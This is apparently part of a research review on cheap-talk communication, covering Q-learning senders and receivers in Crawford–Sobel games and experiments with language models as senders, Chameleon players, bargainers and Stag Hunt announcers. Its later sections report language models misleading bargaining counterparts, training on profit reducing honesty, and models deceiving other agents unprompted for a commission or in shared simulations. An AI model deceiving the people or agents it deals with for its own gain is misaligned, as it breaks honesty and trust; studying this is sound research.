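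Q-learning finds the best response to an opponent with a fixed strategy. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that this is not guaranteed when every player is learning. Condorelli and Furlan therefore needed a stopping rule, and ended a run once neither player's strategy had moved by more than 0.1% for 10,000 rounds in a row, or after 10 million rounds.

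These learners do not condition on earlier rounds, so they cannot punish a partner for misleading them. Cao and colleagues had suggested that their selfish negotiators did not communicate because they had no memory of earlier rounds. Condorelli and Furlan's results show that agents with conflicting interests can communicate without such memory.

### When both players learn

Condorelli and Furlan tested 101 values of the bias b from 0 to 0.5, with 1,000 runs at each. With only six states, the intervals of a partition equilibrium become groups of neighboring states, and we can work out the biases at which each grouping is an equilibrium. For example, a sender might reveal state 0, group 0.2 with 0.4, and group the top three states together. The receiver then responds with 0, 0.3 or 0.8. A sender in state 0.4 has no incentive to induce 0.8 instead of 0.3 as long as its ideal action, 0.4 + b,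 is no higher than 0.55, the midpoint between the two. This grouping is therefore an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.15.

| Groups of states | Biases at which this is an equilibrium | Normalised mutual information | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state separate | 0 to 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 / 0.2–0.4 / 0.6–1 | 0 to 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| 0–0.2 / 0.4–1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.037 |
| 0 / 0.2–1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
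| All states together | Any | 0 | 0.117 |

Additional groupings are equilibria when the bias is below 0.1. The coarse grid makes communication slightly easier than in the continuous game, where the last informative equilibrium disappears at a bias of 0.25.

Play nearly always converged to a partition equilibrium or came very close to one. Senders conveyed substantial information wherever an informative equilibrium existed, though less as the bias rose. At a bias of 0.375, the most common pair of strategies was an exact babbling equilibrium, the only kind possible at that bias.

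At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. They tended to drop to the next one shortly before the better one disappeared. With squared losses, the bias lowers the sender's average payoff by b² in every equilibrium, so the gap between the second and third rows of the table is 0.02 at any bias. In terms of average payoff, then, the sender's preference for the better equilibrium cannot weaken to near indifference as the bias grows, as Condorelli and Furlan suggest it does.

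The sender's preference is weaker in some states. In state 0.4, the gain from sending the middle message instead of the top one is 0.15 − b, where b is the bias, so it falls from 0.04 at a bias of 0.11 to 0.01 at 0.14. When the gain is that small, a small error in the estimates could lead the sender to choose the top message and break the grouping.

Full revelation is an equilibrium at biases below 0.1, but the learners reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had already moved to the three-group equilibrium in the second row. Condorelli and Furlan do not explain this, but small margins may again be part of the reason. At a bias of 0.05, if the receiver believes the message for each state, the sender gains just 0.02 by telling the truth rather than claiming the next state up. As the softmax example showed, a difference of that size barely affects the sender's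 choices at the starting temperature. Learners that explored for longer ended closer to the best equilibrium.

When the sender's bias was above 0.1, where no equilibrium needs more than three messages, reducing the number of messages from six to three made play less noisy but changed little else. Below 0.1, three messages are too few for full revelation, and the learners tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. For biases between 0.05 and 0.1, that equilibrium groups the states in pairs (0 with 0.2, 0.4 with 0.6, 0.8 with 1) and gives the receiver an expected loss of 0.010. With six messages, the learners often ended in the equilibrium with a loss of 0.017. If both patterns hold throughout this range, having fewer messages left both players better off, although Condorelli and Furlan do not make this comparison.

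The main pattern also held with three or nine states, with nine messages, with 21 actions, and with losses that grew in proportion to the error or to its fourth power. The one exception was a variant in which low states were more likely than high ones, where the receiver did worse than under babbling and the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suggest that the receiver may have had several equally good actions to choose from.

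Ties between equally good actions cannot explain this result, because a receiver that picks any best action after each message does at least as well, on average, as one that ignores the messages. Exact ties also do not arise in this variant, because none of the 21 possible groups of neighboring states has an average halfway between two available actions. The receiver must have been failing to choose the best action, so these runs were not at an equilibrium. Why its errors favored the sender remains unexplained.

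### A receiver that adjusts at once, with shared interests

Calvano and colleagues kept the table-based sender but replaced the receiver's table with a *calibrated* receiver, which responds to each message with the correct average of the state, given how the sender currently uses its messages. This receiver cannot distinguish deliberate messages from random experiments. It also ignores its own influence on what the sender learns, as one customer among millions would.

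Their main simulations have 21 states, 0.05 apart, and 21 messages. The temperature falls to 0.0001 and stays there. The sender also picks a message completely at random 0.1% of the time throughout training.

With no bias, this sender always escapes babbling. Suppose it uses all messages equally in every state, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. By chance, the sender then sends message 7 slightly more often in state 0.9, and the receiver's response to it rises to 0.51. In state 0.9, the sender's loss from message 7 falls from 0.160 to 0.152, so it sends the message more. In state 0.1, the loss rises to 0.168, so it sends the message less. Both changes raise the receiver's response further, and message 7 comes to mean a high state.

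This receiver adjusts its action a little in response to any information, which is enough to reward the sender, so the deadlock that Eccles and colleagues described does not arise here.

Exploration can also prevent full revelation, even though both players would prefer it. Suppose the sender names the true state but sends a random message 10% of the time. The calibrated receiver allows for the chance that a message was random, so it chooses 0.14 after the message for 0.1 and 0.095 after the message for 0.05. A sender in state 0.1 does better by naming 0.05. Once it does so, the message for 0.05 covers two states, which encourages the sender to exaggerate in neighboring states as well, and the lowest states merge into a group. The highest states also merge, because there the sender exaggerates upward.

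The sender can learn a grouped code early in training, when the temperature is high and it chooses messages almost at random. That code is still an equilibrium once exploration has fallen, so the sender gets stuck with it. Random messages at the end of training are far too rare to cause the grouping.

Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender can settle only on codes that meet three conditions.

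- Each message covers a run of neighboring states with no gaps.
- The middle state, 0.5, has a message of its own. The receiver reads a message that the sender uses only by accident as 0.5, which is exactly what a sender in the middle state wants.
- The sizes of neighboring groups differ by at most one. A sender at the edge of a group of four is one and a half steps from its own group's average. If the next state had its own message, the sender would be only one step from that, and would use it instead.

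These conditions limit how low welfare can fall. With 21 states, the worst code they allow gives the state 0.5 its own message and divides the states on each side into groups of one, two, three and four, moving outwards. The receiver's expected loss is 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so even this code achieves 98% of the possible improvement. This minimum share approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

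Simulations matched the calculation. Over 1,000 runs that began from babbling, welfare ranged from 98.0% to 99.5%. Over another 1,000 that began from full revelation, it ranged from 98.5% to 99.7%, and no run stayed at 100%. (The proofs assume a learning rate that shrinks over time, while the simulations hold it at 0.05, so the agreement is not automatic.)

Reaching 98% is less demanding than it sounds, because the first few distinctions between states raise payoffs the most. Splitting the 21 states into three equal groups already achieves 89%. The worst stable code has nine groups and a normalised mutual information of only 0.68.

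### Why the code keeps moving when there is a bias

The main theorem on conflicting interests shows that no equilibrium is a stable outcome for this sender when the bias is more than half the distance between neighboring states (0.025 with 21 states). Above that level, a sender whose messages were believed would always rather report the next state up.

Calvano and colleagues prove the theorem by showing that every equilibrium fails in one of two ways. In the first, the sender uses several messages interchangeably for the same group of states. A slight difference in how the sender uses these messages makes one indicate a slightly higher state than another, and learning amplifies the difference, as it does under babbling.

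In the second, each group has a single message, and because there are fewer groups than states, some messages are left over. The sender still sends these when exploring, equally often in every state, so the receiver responds to them with the action 0.5. A sender in a state near 0.5 − b wants an action close to that, so it switches from its group's message to a leftover one. In the textbook version of the game, the equilibrium survives because the receiver can interpret unused messages in a way that removes the incentive to switch. Under permanent exploration, every message is used, so the receiver cannot choose how to interpret the leftover ones.

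Calvano and colleagues also prove that if the sender's code settles, it settles close to an equilibrium. Together, the two theorems imply that the code keeps changing forever.

The simulations show how. At the top of the range, the sender pools several states under one message, and this part is stable. Below a cutoff, almost every state has its own message at any moment, but the meanings keep shifting:

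1. The sender in a low state starts using the message for a higher state, because it wants a higher action.
2. The receiver notices that the message now covers lower states too, and lowers its response.
3. The sender in the higher state now gets too low an action, so it moves to a message higher still.
4. The message that once meant the lowest state falls out of use. Only random experiments produce it, so the receiver reads it as 0.5.
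5. A sender a little below the middle adopts that message to get away from its imitators, and the process begins again.

Calvano and colleagues call this an "escalator". The same patterns appeared in variants where some receivers took every message literally, or where the sender faced a small penalty for departing from literal meaning. In these variants, the messages also tended to keep their literal meanings.

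Both players did better in these cycles than in the best equilibrium at each bias b that Calvano and colleagues simulated. This is possible because messages in an equilibrium must be vague enough to remove the sender's incentive to exaggerate. During a cycle, the sender always has that incentive and acts on it, but the receiver immediately corrects for the new meaning. When the receiver is calibrated, the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b², so a more precise code helps both players even if it isn't an equilibrium.

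The receiver can lose much less at some points in a cycle than in the best equilibrium. With 21 states and a bias of 0.2, the sender in the best equilibrium only distinguishes the lowest three states from the other 18, and the receiver loses 0.058. If at some point in a cycle the sender pooled the top nine states and identified each of the others exactly, the receiver would lose only 0.007.

When the sender and receiver share interests, a sender whose exploration temperature falls very slowly to a very low level nearly always learns to reveal everything, but if the sender is biased, lowering the temperature more slowly leaves it in a worse cycle. Someone who does not know whether there is a bias therefore cannot choose the best speed in advance.

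This seems to contradict Condorelli and Furlan, whose learners got closer to the best equilibrium when they explored for longer. But their learners started below that equilibrium's payoff, while Calvano and colleagues' sender was above it, so longer exploration may bring both towards the same level. The published results don't show whether this happens, because Calvano and colleagues rescale the payoffs for each bias to run from 0 to 1, which hides how much the sender loses.

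### Why one study finds convergence and the other finds cycles

The two studies overlap in the biases they cover, but they differ in several other respects.

| Feature | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Learns from its own table | Always gives the correct average |
| Exploration | Fades towards zero | Continues at a low level |
| States in the main game | 6 | 21 |
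| End of a run with a bias | Strategies stay still for 10,000 rounds, or 10 million rounds pass | 10 million rounds |

Grid size does not explain the difference. The theorem holds for any number of states once the bias is large enough, and with six states the threshold is 0.1. Condorelli and Furlan's learners settled at biases between 0.1 and 0.3, where Calvano and colleagues' sender provably would not. Grid size matters only below the threshold, where full revelation is still an equilibrium and the theorem does not apply.

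Exploration matters to the proof. In the three-group equilibrium at a bias of 0.12, a sender in state 0.4 gets a response of 0.3 but wants 0.52. If the receiver responded to an unused message with 0.5, this sender would switch to that message and the equilibrium would break down. In Condorelli and Furlan's game, the sender eventually stops trying unused messages, so the receiver's estimates for them stop changing. When they gave the sender nine messages for six states, they observed that the receiver's responses to the spare messages gave the sender no reason to use them.

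Permanent exploration therefore provably prevents convergence when the receiver is calibrated. It is only a conjecture that fading exploration would restore convergence with the same receiver.

A calibrated receiver changes its reading of a message as soon as the sender's habits change, even if the message almost never arrives, whereas a receiver that uses a table has to receive the message and try different answers before it can adjust. Calvano and colleagues prove that their results still hold for a receiver that learns, as long as it eventually learns much faster than the sender. For slower receivers, they conjecture that communication would become less informative and might collapse into babbling.

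Condorelli and Furlan's results count somewhat against the stronger version of that conjecture. Their two players had the same learning rate, but the receiver had almost twice as many entries to fill in, so it was probably the slower learner, yet play did not end in babbling. However, exploration faded in those runs, so they do not show what a slow receiver would do if the sender kept experimenting.

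The stopping rule could make a slow cycle look like convergence. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, only 0.1% of messages are random, so any particular message is tried at random in any particular state only about once in 440,000 rounds. A cycle that depended on such trials could easily pause for 10,000 rounds. This does not explain Condorelli and Furlan's main result, since most of their runs ended at or very near an equilibrium, and a cycle stopped at an arbitrary point generally would not. But those equilibria might not have lasted if the learners had kept exploring.

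Exploration and receiver speed are the most likely causes, but they changed together. Testing a calibrated receiver with fading exploration and a table-based receiver with permanent exploration would help separate their effects, but neither study reports these experiments.

A fast receiver is not enough to produce cycles. Gordon and colleagues prove that play converges even when both players adjust at once, in a setting where higher messages always go with higher states. That fixed order would prevent the escalator's last step, in which a message that meant the lowest state comes to mean a state near the middle.

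Evolutionary models show that exaggeration and near-equilibrium play can occur together. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* (Krieger, 2023) simulated populations of speakers and listeners with three states and three words. Players with higher payoffs had more offspring, who learned their parents' language imperfectly and occasionally adopted a random one. Every population began with a separate word for each state. After 1,000 generations, speakers typically used three words if the average bias was below about 0.17, two words up to about 0.33, and one word beyond that. The most common languages were usually the most informative ones that equilibrium allows.

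Languages in this model lost words because speakers exaggerated. Speakers began to use the word for an intense state to describe milder ones, and listeners came to take it as a sign of a milder state. Krieger compares this with English intensifiers such as "very" and "so", which lose force and are replaced by new ones. Random changes never stop in this model, but the populations still spent most of their time near equilibrium. Constant randomness alone does not raise communication above the equilibrium limit, at least when listeners adapt no faster than speakers.

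### Does a code have to be an equilibrium to last?

Garrido-Merchán claims in the survey that a code which is not an equilibrium "will not survive training". The circle game already counted against this, but only over runs of limited length. The escalator is stronger evidence, because Calvano and colleagues prove that their sender's code never settles. It also bears on a second claim in the survey, that agents with conflicting interests can communicate no more finely than the number of intervals in the best partition equilibrium allows.

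The first claim is true of the escalator in a narrow sense, since no single code lasts. But the equilibrium codes do not last either, and the hard limit does not follow, because it applies only if learning settles. While the code keeps changing, communication can stay above the limit indefinitely.

Calvano and colleagues' sender keeps exaggerating because it updates each estimate as if the receiver's readings were fixed. A leader who commits to a strategy would take into account that using a message more often changes how the receiver reads it. In this game, such a sender would reveal everything, because that minimises its own expected loss. Calvano and colleagues' sender therefore does not behave like a leader, which counts against the objection that the escalator is no longer cheap talk. That objection relies on Garrido-Merchán, who treats a slow learner facing a fast one as a leader, and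 on the fact that a sender with commitment is not subject to the Crawford–Sobel limit.

The survey's limit describes Condorelli and Furlan's learners well at biases between 0.1 and 0.3. Below 0.1, full revelation is an equilibrium, so the limit does not restrict how much the learners can reveal, but they still revealed less than they could have.

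## Language models as senders of private information

Condorelli and Furlan's learners started with meaningless messages and learned how to use them over many thousands of rounds. A language model starts with a language the receiver already understands, so a message such as "0.34" or "somewhere in the upper half" has meaning before play begins. In most experiments, the model also plays only once and does not learn from its payoff.

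The deadlock in which neither side has a reason to start communicating therefore does not arise, but the sender also cannot move towards an equilibrium by trial and error. A language model that plays a partition equilibrium must either work out the solution from the prompt or recall it from its training text.

Developers train language models to follow instructions, to be helpful and usually to tell the truth, and any of these habits could outweigh a payoff formula in a prompt.

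### Eight models in the Crawford–Sobel game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders, using five biases and five prompt frames, in 39,569 calls. In each prompt, they gave the model the state, the bias and a description of its payoff, and asked for one short message with no explanation. A neutral frame added nothing else. In another frame, they told the model to maximise its own payoff, and in an honesty frame, they called it an advisor and stressed accurate and honest communication.

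Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted a statistical receiver after the messages had been sent, rather than having a second model read them. For each combination of model, bias and frame, they used four fifths of the messages to fit the relationship between message and state, then estimated the state from the remaining fifth. The receiver is therefore calibrated, like the one in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

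| Bias | Intervals in the best equilibrium | Normalised mutual information in that equilibrium | Observed normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as the bias rose, as the theory predicts, but the drop was small. They conveyed 1.8 times as much information as the best equilibrium at the lowest positive bias, and 4.5 times as much at the highest. The models overcommunicated more than human subjects did in experiments, although the designs differ too much for an exact comparison.

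The fall from 0.960 to 0.815 probably overstates how much useful information the models held back. Each of the 20 bins is only 0.05 wide, so small errors often put the receiver's action in the wrong bin. A receiver whose action was always 0.01 too high would score only about 0.84, but its expected loss would be just 0.0001.

The results are clearer when measured by payoffs. An earlier version of the study tested four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) in 12,000 calls. At a bias of 0.12, the receiver's loss was 0.0103, compared with 0.0352 in the best equilibrium and 0.0833 under babbling. At a bias of 0.04, the receiver's loss was 0.0010, about a thirteenth of the loss in the best equilibrium.

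The four models responded differently to the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.969 on normalised mutual information, and its score barely changed as the bias rose. Gemini revealed the least on average, at 0.776, but the scores of GPT-4o and Llama fell faster.

### The typical message is the state plus the bias

The models rarely named an interval. In the four-model version, 98.4% of messages contained a number, usually one close to ω + b. In the house example, an agent who knows that the right bid is $430,000 and wants a bid $4,000 higher would write "$434,000".

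Hasani Balyani and colleagues checked this by fitting a straight line to the numbers the four models sent. If a model always sends ω + b, the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of b.

| Bias | Slope | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.994 | 0.035 |
| 0.08 | 0.968 | 0.077 |
| 0.12 | 0.904 | 0.130 |

The flatter slope at high bias may be partly due to the upper limit on actions. At a bias of 0.12, a sender in any state above 0.88 wants an action above 1, which the receiver cannot choose. If the sender sends "1" in all those states, the receiver cannot tell them apart. But this would reduce the slope only to 0.96 and normalised mutual information to about 0.96, so the models must also have departed from the rule in other ways.

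A calibrated receiver can undo the exaggeration. A buyer who knows that this agent always adds $4,000 reads "$434,000" and bids $430,000. The buyer loses nothing, and the agent loses b², or 0.0016, because the bid is $4,000 below the one it wanted. A buyer who took the figure at face value would bid the $434,000 the agent wanted and would lose 0.0016 instead of the agent.

The same message can fully inform one reader and mislead another. A bare number is ambiguous because it could be a false report of the state or an open request for an action. Mutual information does not distinguish between these readings, since it measures only whether the state can be recovered from the message.

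### Why the result does not prove honesty

Revealing more than equilibrium allows did not leave the sender worse off against this receiver. If a model had named intervals instead, the receiver would have learned what they meant and responded with their midpoints. The sender would still have lost b² because of the bias, plus an additional amount because of the receiver's imprecision.

| Bias | Sender's loss if the receiver recovers the state | Sender's loss with the four models' messages | Sender's loss in the best equilibrium |
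|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0026 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0099 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0247 | 0.0496 |

(The third column adds b² to the receiver's measured loss.)

The partition would have roughly doubled the sender's loss at biases of 0.01 and 0.12, and more than doubled it in between. A completely selfish sender that knew it would face this receiver would therefore choose to be precise.

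This result is consistent with Crawford and Sobel. Full revelation is unstable in their model because the sender can exaggerate further without changing how the receiver interprets messages. Here, the receiver learned from the messages each model sent, so if a model had always added $8,000, the receiver would have subtracted $8,000. The sender was in effect choosing a whole reporting rule, much like a sender with commitment, and could not gain by exaggerating.

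The prompts told the models that a receiver would read the message and act, but not that it would first learn their messaging patterns. The models' messages therefore carried no penalty for a reason the prompts left out, and the results do not show whether the messages would have been as informative if informing the receiver had lowered the models' payoffs.

Researchers could test honesty more directly by telling the model in the prompt that the receiver believes any number it reads. The sender would then lose b² by sending ω and nothing by sending ω + b, so a model that kept adding the bias would be misleading the receiver for its own benefit.

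### Knowing the partition and playing it

A model may fail to play the partition because it cannot work it out (capability) or because it tends not to use it (propensity). To separate the two, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has and asked for the partition. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, could state the correct partition, but the other models never did.

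Even with the hint, the model still has to calculate where the boundaries fall. But the hint supplies two important steps, that the answer is a partition and how many intervals fit, so success with it does not show that a model would find the equilibrium on its own.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also ran a control in which the hint gave the wrong number of intervals. At a bias of 0.04, a model that uses a hint of three should give boundaries of 0.173 and 0.507, which do form an equilibrium. With a hint of five, the formula gives a first interval of length −0.12, so the model should report that no such partition exists. A model that has memorised the answer for this bias might give the four-interval partition with either hint.

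Even so, the control doesn't show whether the models compute the partition or recall it. A model could remember the rule that each interval is 4b longer than the last and apply it to any number it receives, without repeating a stored answer or deriving the rule from the players' incentives. A game with an unfamiliar payoff formula and no published solution would be a better test.

Overcommunication is weak evidence of propensity in the models that failed even with the hint, because they could not have chosen a strategy they were unable to find. Some may not have understood the game. In the four-model version, Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked each model 15 times which action each player wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right every time, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 10 times and Llama once. Llama tended to answer with the ends of the range, so its informative messages may just repeat numbers from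 the prompt.

The reasoning models show a clearer gap between what they can state and what they do. But the partition would have given them a lower payoff here, so the gap is not evidence that they avoid vagueness when it would raise their payoff.

### How a decoder reversed a result

All these figures depend on the *decoder*, the program that turns each message into the receiver's action. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' first decoder made one model appear to reveal less than the equilibrium amount when it actually revealed more. They found the error by reading the raw messages.

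The four-model version shows how such a mistake can happen. A standard way to analyse text is to convert each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and predict the state from that. Embeddings are useful for detecting when two sentences are about the same thing, but the one used here could not recover the value of a string such as "0.0592". Hasani Balyani and colleagues compared four decoders on the same messages.

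| Decoder | Average normalised mutual information at positive biases | Variance in the state explained at zero bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the number | 0.70 | 100% |
| Reads the number, or uses the embedding if there is none | 0.86 | 99% |
| Embedding only, linear prediction | 0.30 | 53% |
| Embedding only, most similar messages | 0.24 | not reported |

The average for the best equilibrium is 0.32. Using either of the embedding-only decoders on the same messages would have led to the conclusion that language models reveal slightly less than theory allows.

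The last column is a check on the decoder. At zero bias a sender has no reason to hide anything, and these models almost always reported the state exactly, so a decoder that explains only half of the variance is not decoding the messages properly. Hasani Balyani and colleagues decided in advance to count anything below 80% as a failure. Each model needs to be checked separately, because a decoder can work well on the pooled data and still fail for one model that words its messages differently. Gemini was the only one of the four models that sometimes left out the number.

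### A game in which vagueness pays

A better test of strategic vagueness needs a live opponent and a sender that loses by saying too much. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026) uses The Chameleon, a party game that has both.

In their version, four players see a list of 16 words. Three know the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Nobody else knows who the chameleon is. Each player says one word in turn, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. If they pick the wrong player, the chameleon wins. If they catch the chameleon, it can still win by guessing the secret word.

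The three informed players therefore have to convince each other that they know the word without revealing it to the chameleon. If the secret word is "dolphin" in a list of animals, the clue "water" shows some knowledge but leaves several candidates, while "Flipper" gives the word away. A completely uninformative clue protects the word but makes the chameleon impossible to spot.

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 games with each of six models as the informed players, always against GPT-5 as the chameleon.

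| Informed players | Caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |
| Always say the same word (calculated) | 25% | 6% | 23% |

The last row shows how well the informed players could do by ignoring the secret word. If they all say the same fixed word and always vote for the first player, they catch the chameleon a quarter of the time, and it then has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. Every model did much worse. GPT-5 was the best at catching the chameleon but lost every game because its clues revealed the word.

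The 23% is not quite a fair target because it assumes that the players agreed on a plan beforehand, which the models could not do. The chameleon's success rate does not depend on that assumption. The chameleon guessed the word at least 82% of the time, so the clues contained far more information than they should have.

Better play is possible in theory. In the longer technical report, Karabag and colleagues (2025) analyse a strategy in which each clue rules out some of the remaining words but leaves the rest equally likely. With many players, this strategy wins more often than always giving the same clue, while giving clues that clearly distinguish every word almost always loses.

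The technical report also bears on capability and propensity. Karabag and colleagues instructed models to conceal more or less information, and found that the instructed level corresponded to a consistent direction in the models' internal activity. The instructions alone barely changed the results, even at the most extreme setting. But when the researchers pushed the activity further in the same direction, the chameleon guessed the word less often and the informed players won more often.

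The models could therefore give vaguer clues than usual, but prompting alone did not get them to. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models partly understand how to conceal information but misjudge how much a clue reveals to others. The experiments do not test that explanation directly, and making clues vaguer in general is easier than knowing when to be vague.

These results weaken the idea that language models reveal a lot only because it is in their interest. They did so in The Chameleon, where it was clearly not in their interest, as well as in the Crawford–Sobel benchmark, where it was. GPT-5 and the other models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play better.

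### Live counterparts with opposed interests

Language models do not always reveal private information so readily. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each model had a private price limit, a maximum for the buyer and a minimum for the seller. In each of up to six rounds, both sent an offer and a free-text message. In some games, one model was given both limits, while the other was given only its own limit and a range that contained its counterpart's.

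GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and scored how honest the informed side was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even at its own expense. The five models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.01 and 1.26.

The incentives differ from those in the Crawford–Sobel benchmark. A seller can lose money by revealing that it would accept $1.29, because the buyer then has little reason to offer much more. A sender facing a calibrated receiver does not have this problem. But these models did not gain from misleading their counterparts. The informed side received between 28% and 42% of the available surplus, less than an equal split.

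The scores are limited evidence about honesty because they come from a single language model's judgment and there is no equilibrium calculation of how honest a rational bargainer would have been. They still show that models which freely reveal a number in one game can misrepresent a private number in another.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, inside the game and rewarded it only for its own profit. Training only the buyer lowered its honesty score by 0.35, and training only the seller lowered its score by up to 0.72. The trained side also got better prices. Training on a game's rewards can therefore change the habits a model brings to the game, even when the reward has no term for deception.

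Other models have misled live receivers without any training in the game. Pham found in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) that some did so for a commission, without being told to mislead.

Conflict of interest does not fully predict when language models deceive. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation where they could talk freely. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. They classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive among agents with fully aligned goals, 21.65% among competing agents and 19.31% in mixed groups. These percentages do not account for how often each kind of agent had an opportunity to deceive, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that models deceive only when they benefit from it.

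### Why language models overcommunicate

Hasani Balyani and colleagues' main hypothesis was that training makes models too truthful to exploit the game. In the four-model version, senders conveyed almost the same amount of information under the payoff and honesty frames, which is consistent with a habit of truthfulness that prompts do not easily override. But all the models had been through this training, so the study cannot show that it caused their behavior. Comparing a model before and after the training would help test the hypothesis.

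Honesty training also does not explain why the models added the bias, because a truthful model would send ω. In the four-model version, the average offset was close to the full bias, so probably few of the messages sent under the honesty frame, which made up a third of the total, left the bias out.

Literal instruction-following explains the offset better. The prompt gives the model ω, b and a payoff that is highest when the action equals ω + b. A model that computes this number and sends it is following the instructions without accounting for how the receiver will interpret the message. The prompt also gives the state to six decimal places, which makes a number the natural reply.

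Limited strategic reasoning predicts the same message. The models behaved like some of Cai and Wang's human senders, who named the action they wanted and expected to be believed. Minozzi and Woon found that people also exaggerate when they can write freely, so the pattern is not limited to machines or numerical messages.

The two explanations predict different messages if the prompt adds that the receiver knows the bias and will subtract it. A model that reasons about the receiver should send ω + 2b, while one that only reports the best action in the payoff formula should still send ω + b. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did not run this test.

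The weakest of the four explanations is that the models were replying sensibly to a calibrated receiver. It describes their payoffs correctly, but the models had no information that the receiver would be calibrated. It also cannot explain why they chose ω + b, because any code with a different message for every state, including the plain truth, would have served them equally well. And in The Chameleon, models kept revealing too much even when doing so lost them the game.

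Literal instruction-following and shallow reasoning about the receiver therefore fit the Crawford–Sobel results best. Shallow reasoning also fits the overly revealing clues in The Chameleon. Honesty training may still contribute, especially to the models' preference for a precise number over a vague phrase. The bargaining results suggest that honesty training has less influence when the prompt sets up a familiar contest, such as haggling over a price, where people also commonly hide their limits.

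## Language models announcing what they will do, and when they lie

In the Crawford–Sobel game, the sender describes something it cannot change, such as the right bid for the house. Players can also use cheap talk to announce their own moves. The sender then decides whether the message comes true, so the receiver has to work out whether the sender would still want to keep its word if the receiver believed it.

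### When an announcement is believable

Suppose one of two players announces a choice, A or B, and then both players choose A or B at the same time. The table gives the announcer's payoff first and the listener's second.

| | Listener plays A | Listener plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Announcer plays A | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Announcer plays B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *Stag Hunt*, a game in which both players do best by choosing A together but B is safer. If the announcer says "A" and the listener believes it, the listener plays A to get 5 instead of 3. The announcer then gets 5 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so the announcement is believable.

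Saying "A" doesn't prove that the announcer will play A, though. An announcer who has already settled on B, perhaps for fear of getting 0, would also say "A", because B scores 3 if the listener plays A and only 1 if the listener plays B. This problem disappears if B scores the same whatever the listener does.

Swapping the 5s and the 3s turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. An announcer who says "A" and is believed now gets 5 by playing B and only 3 by playing A. The announcer also does better with B if the listener plays B, so in a single round the listener learns nothing from the announcement. If the players will meet again, the announcer may keep its word to avoid retaliation.

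In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Neither player has reason to believe the other's announcement, because a player who reveals its choice loses.

### A one-word channel in a Stag Hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a Stag Hunt with four players. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, the stag hunters get 0. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so a model that plans to hunt hare gains nothing by announcing "stag". Announcements in this game should therefore be about as believable as cheap talk can be.

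Groups of four different models never cooperated without communicating. According to the published abstract, cooperation rose to 48.3% when each model could broadcast one word before choosing.

A preprint with the same title, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), gives 96.7%. The lower figure is almost exactly half of this, which suggests a change in how cooperation was counted rather than in how the models played. One guess is that the lower figure counts both of the responses each model gives per round when it can talk, a word and then a choice, which would halve the rate. The preprint's payoffs do support a high figure for a second kind of group, two pairs of related models. With talk, these groups averaged the maximum of 30 points over three rounds, so they must have cooperated every time. Without talk, they cooperated 52.2% of the time.

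The word "stag" made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well. Madmoun and Lahlou say this is because such words don't name an action.

They also tested talk in a game where four players contribute tokens to a shared pot, which is multiplied and split equally. With a multiplier of 1.6, a player gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so it gains by promising to contribute and then keeping its tokens. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71%. With a multiplier of 4, a player gets back the whole token and gains nothing by breaking its promise, and talk raised contributions from 55% to 100%.

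Madmoun and Lahlou report that talk lowered payoffs at the smaller multiplier, but their payoff totals look unreliable. At the larger multiplier, full contribution yields 80 tokens a round, or 800 over the ten rounds they describe, but they report 480, which would be the total for only six rounds.

### Misstating a choice when a lie could pay

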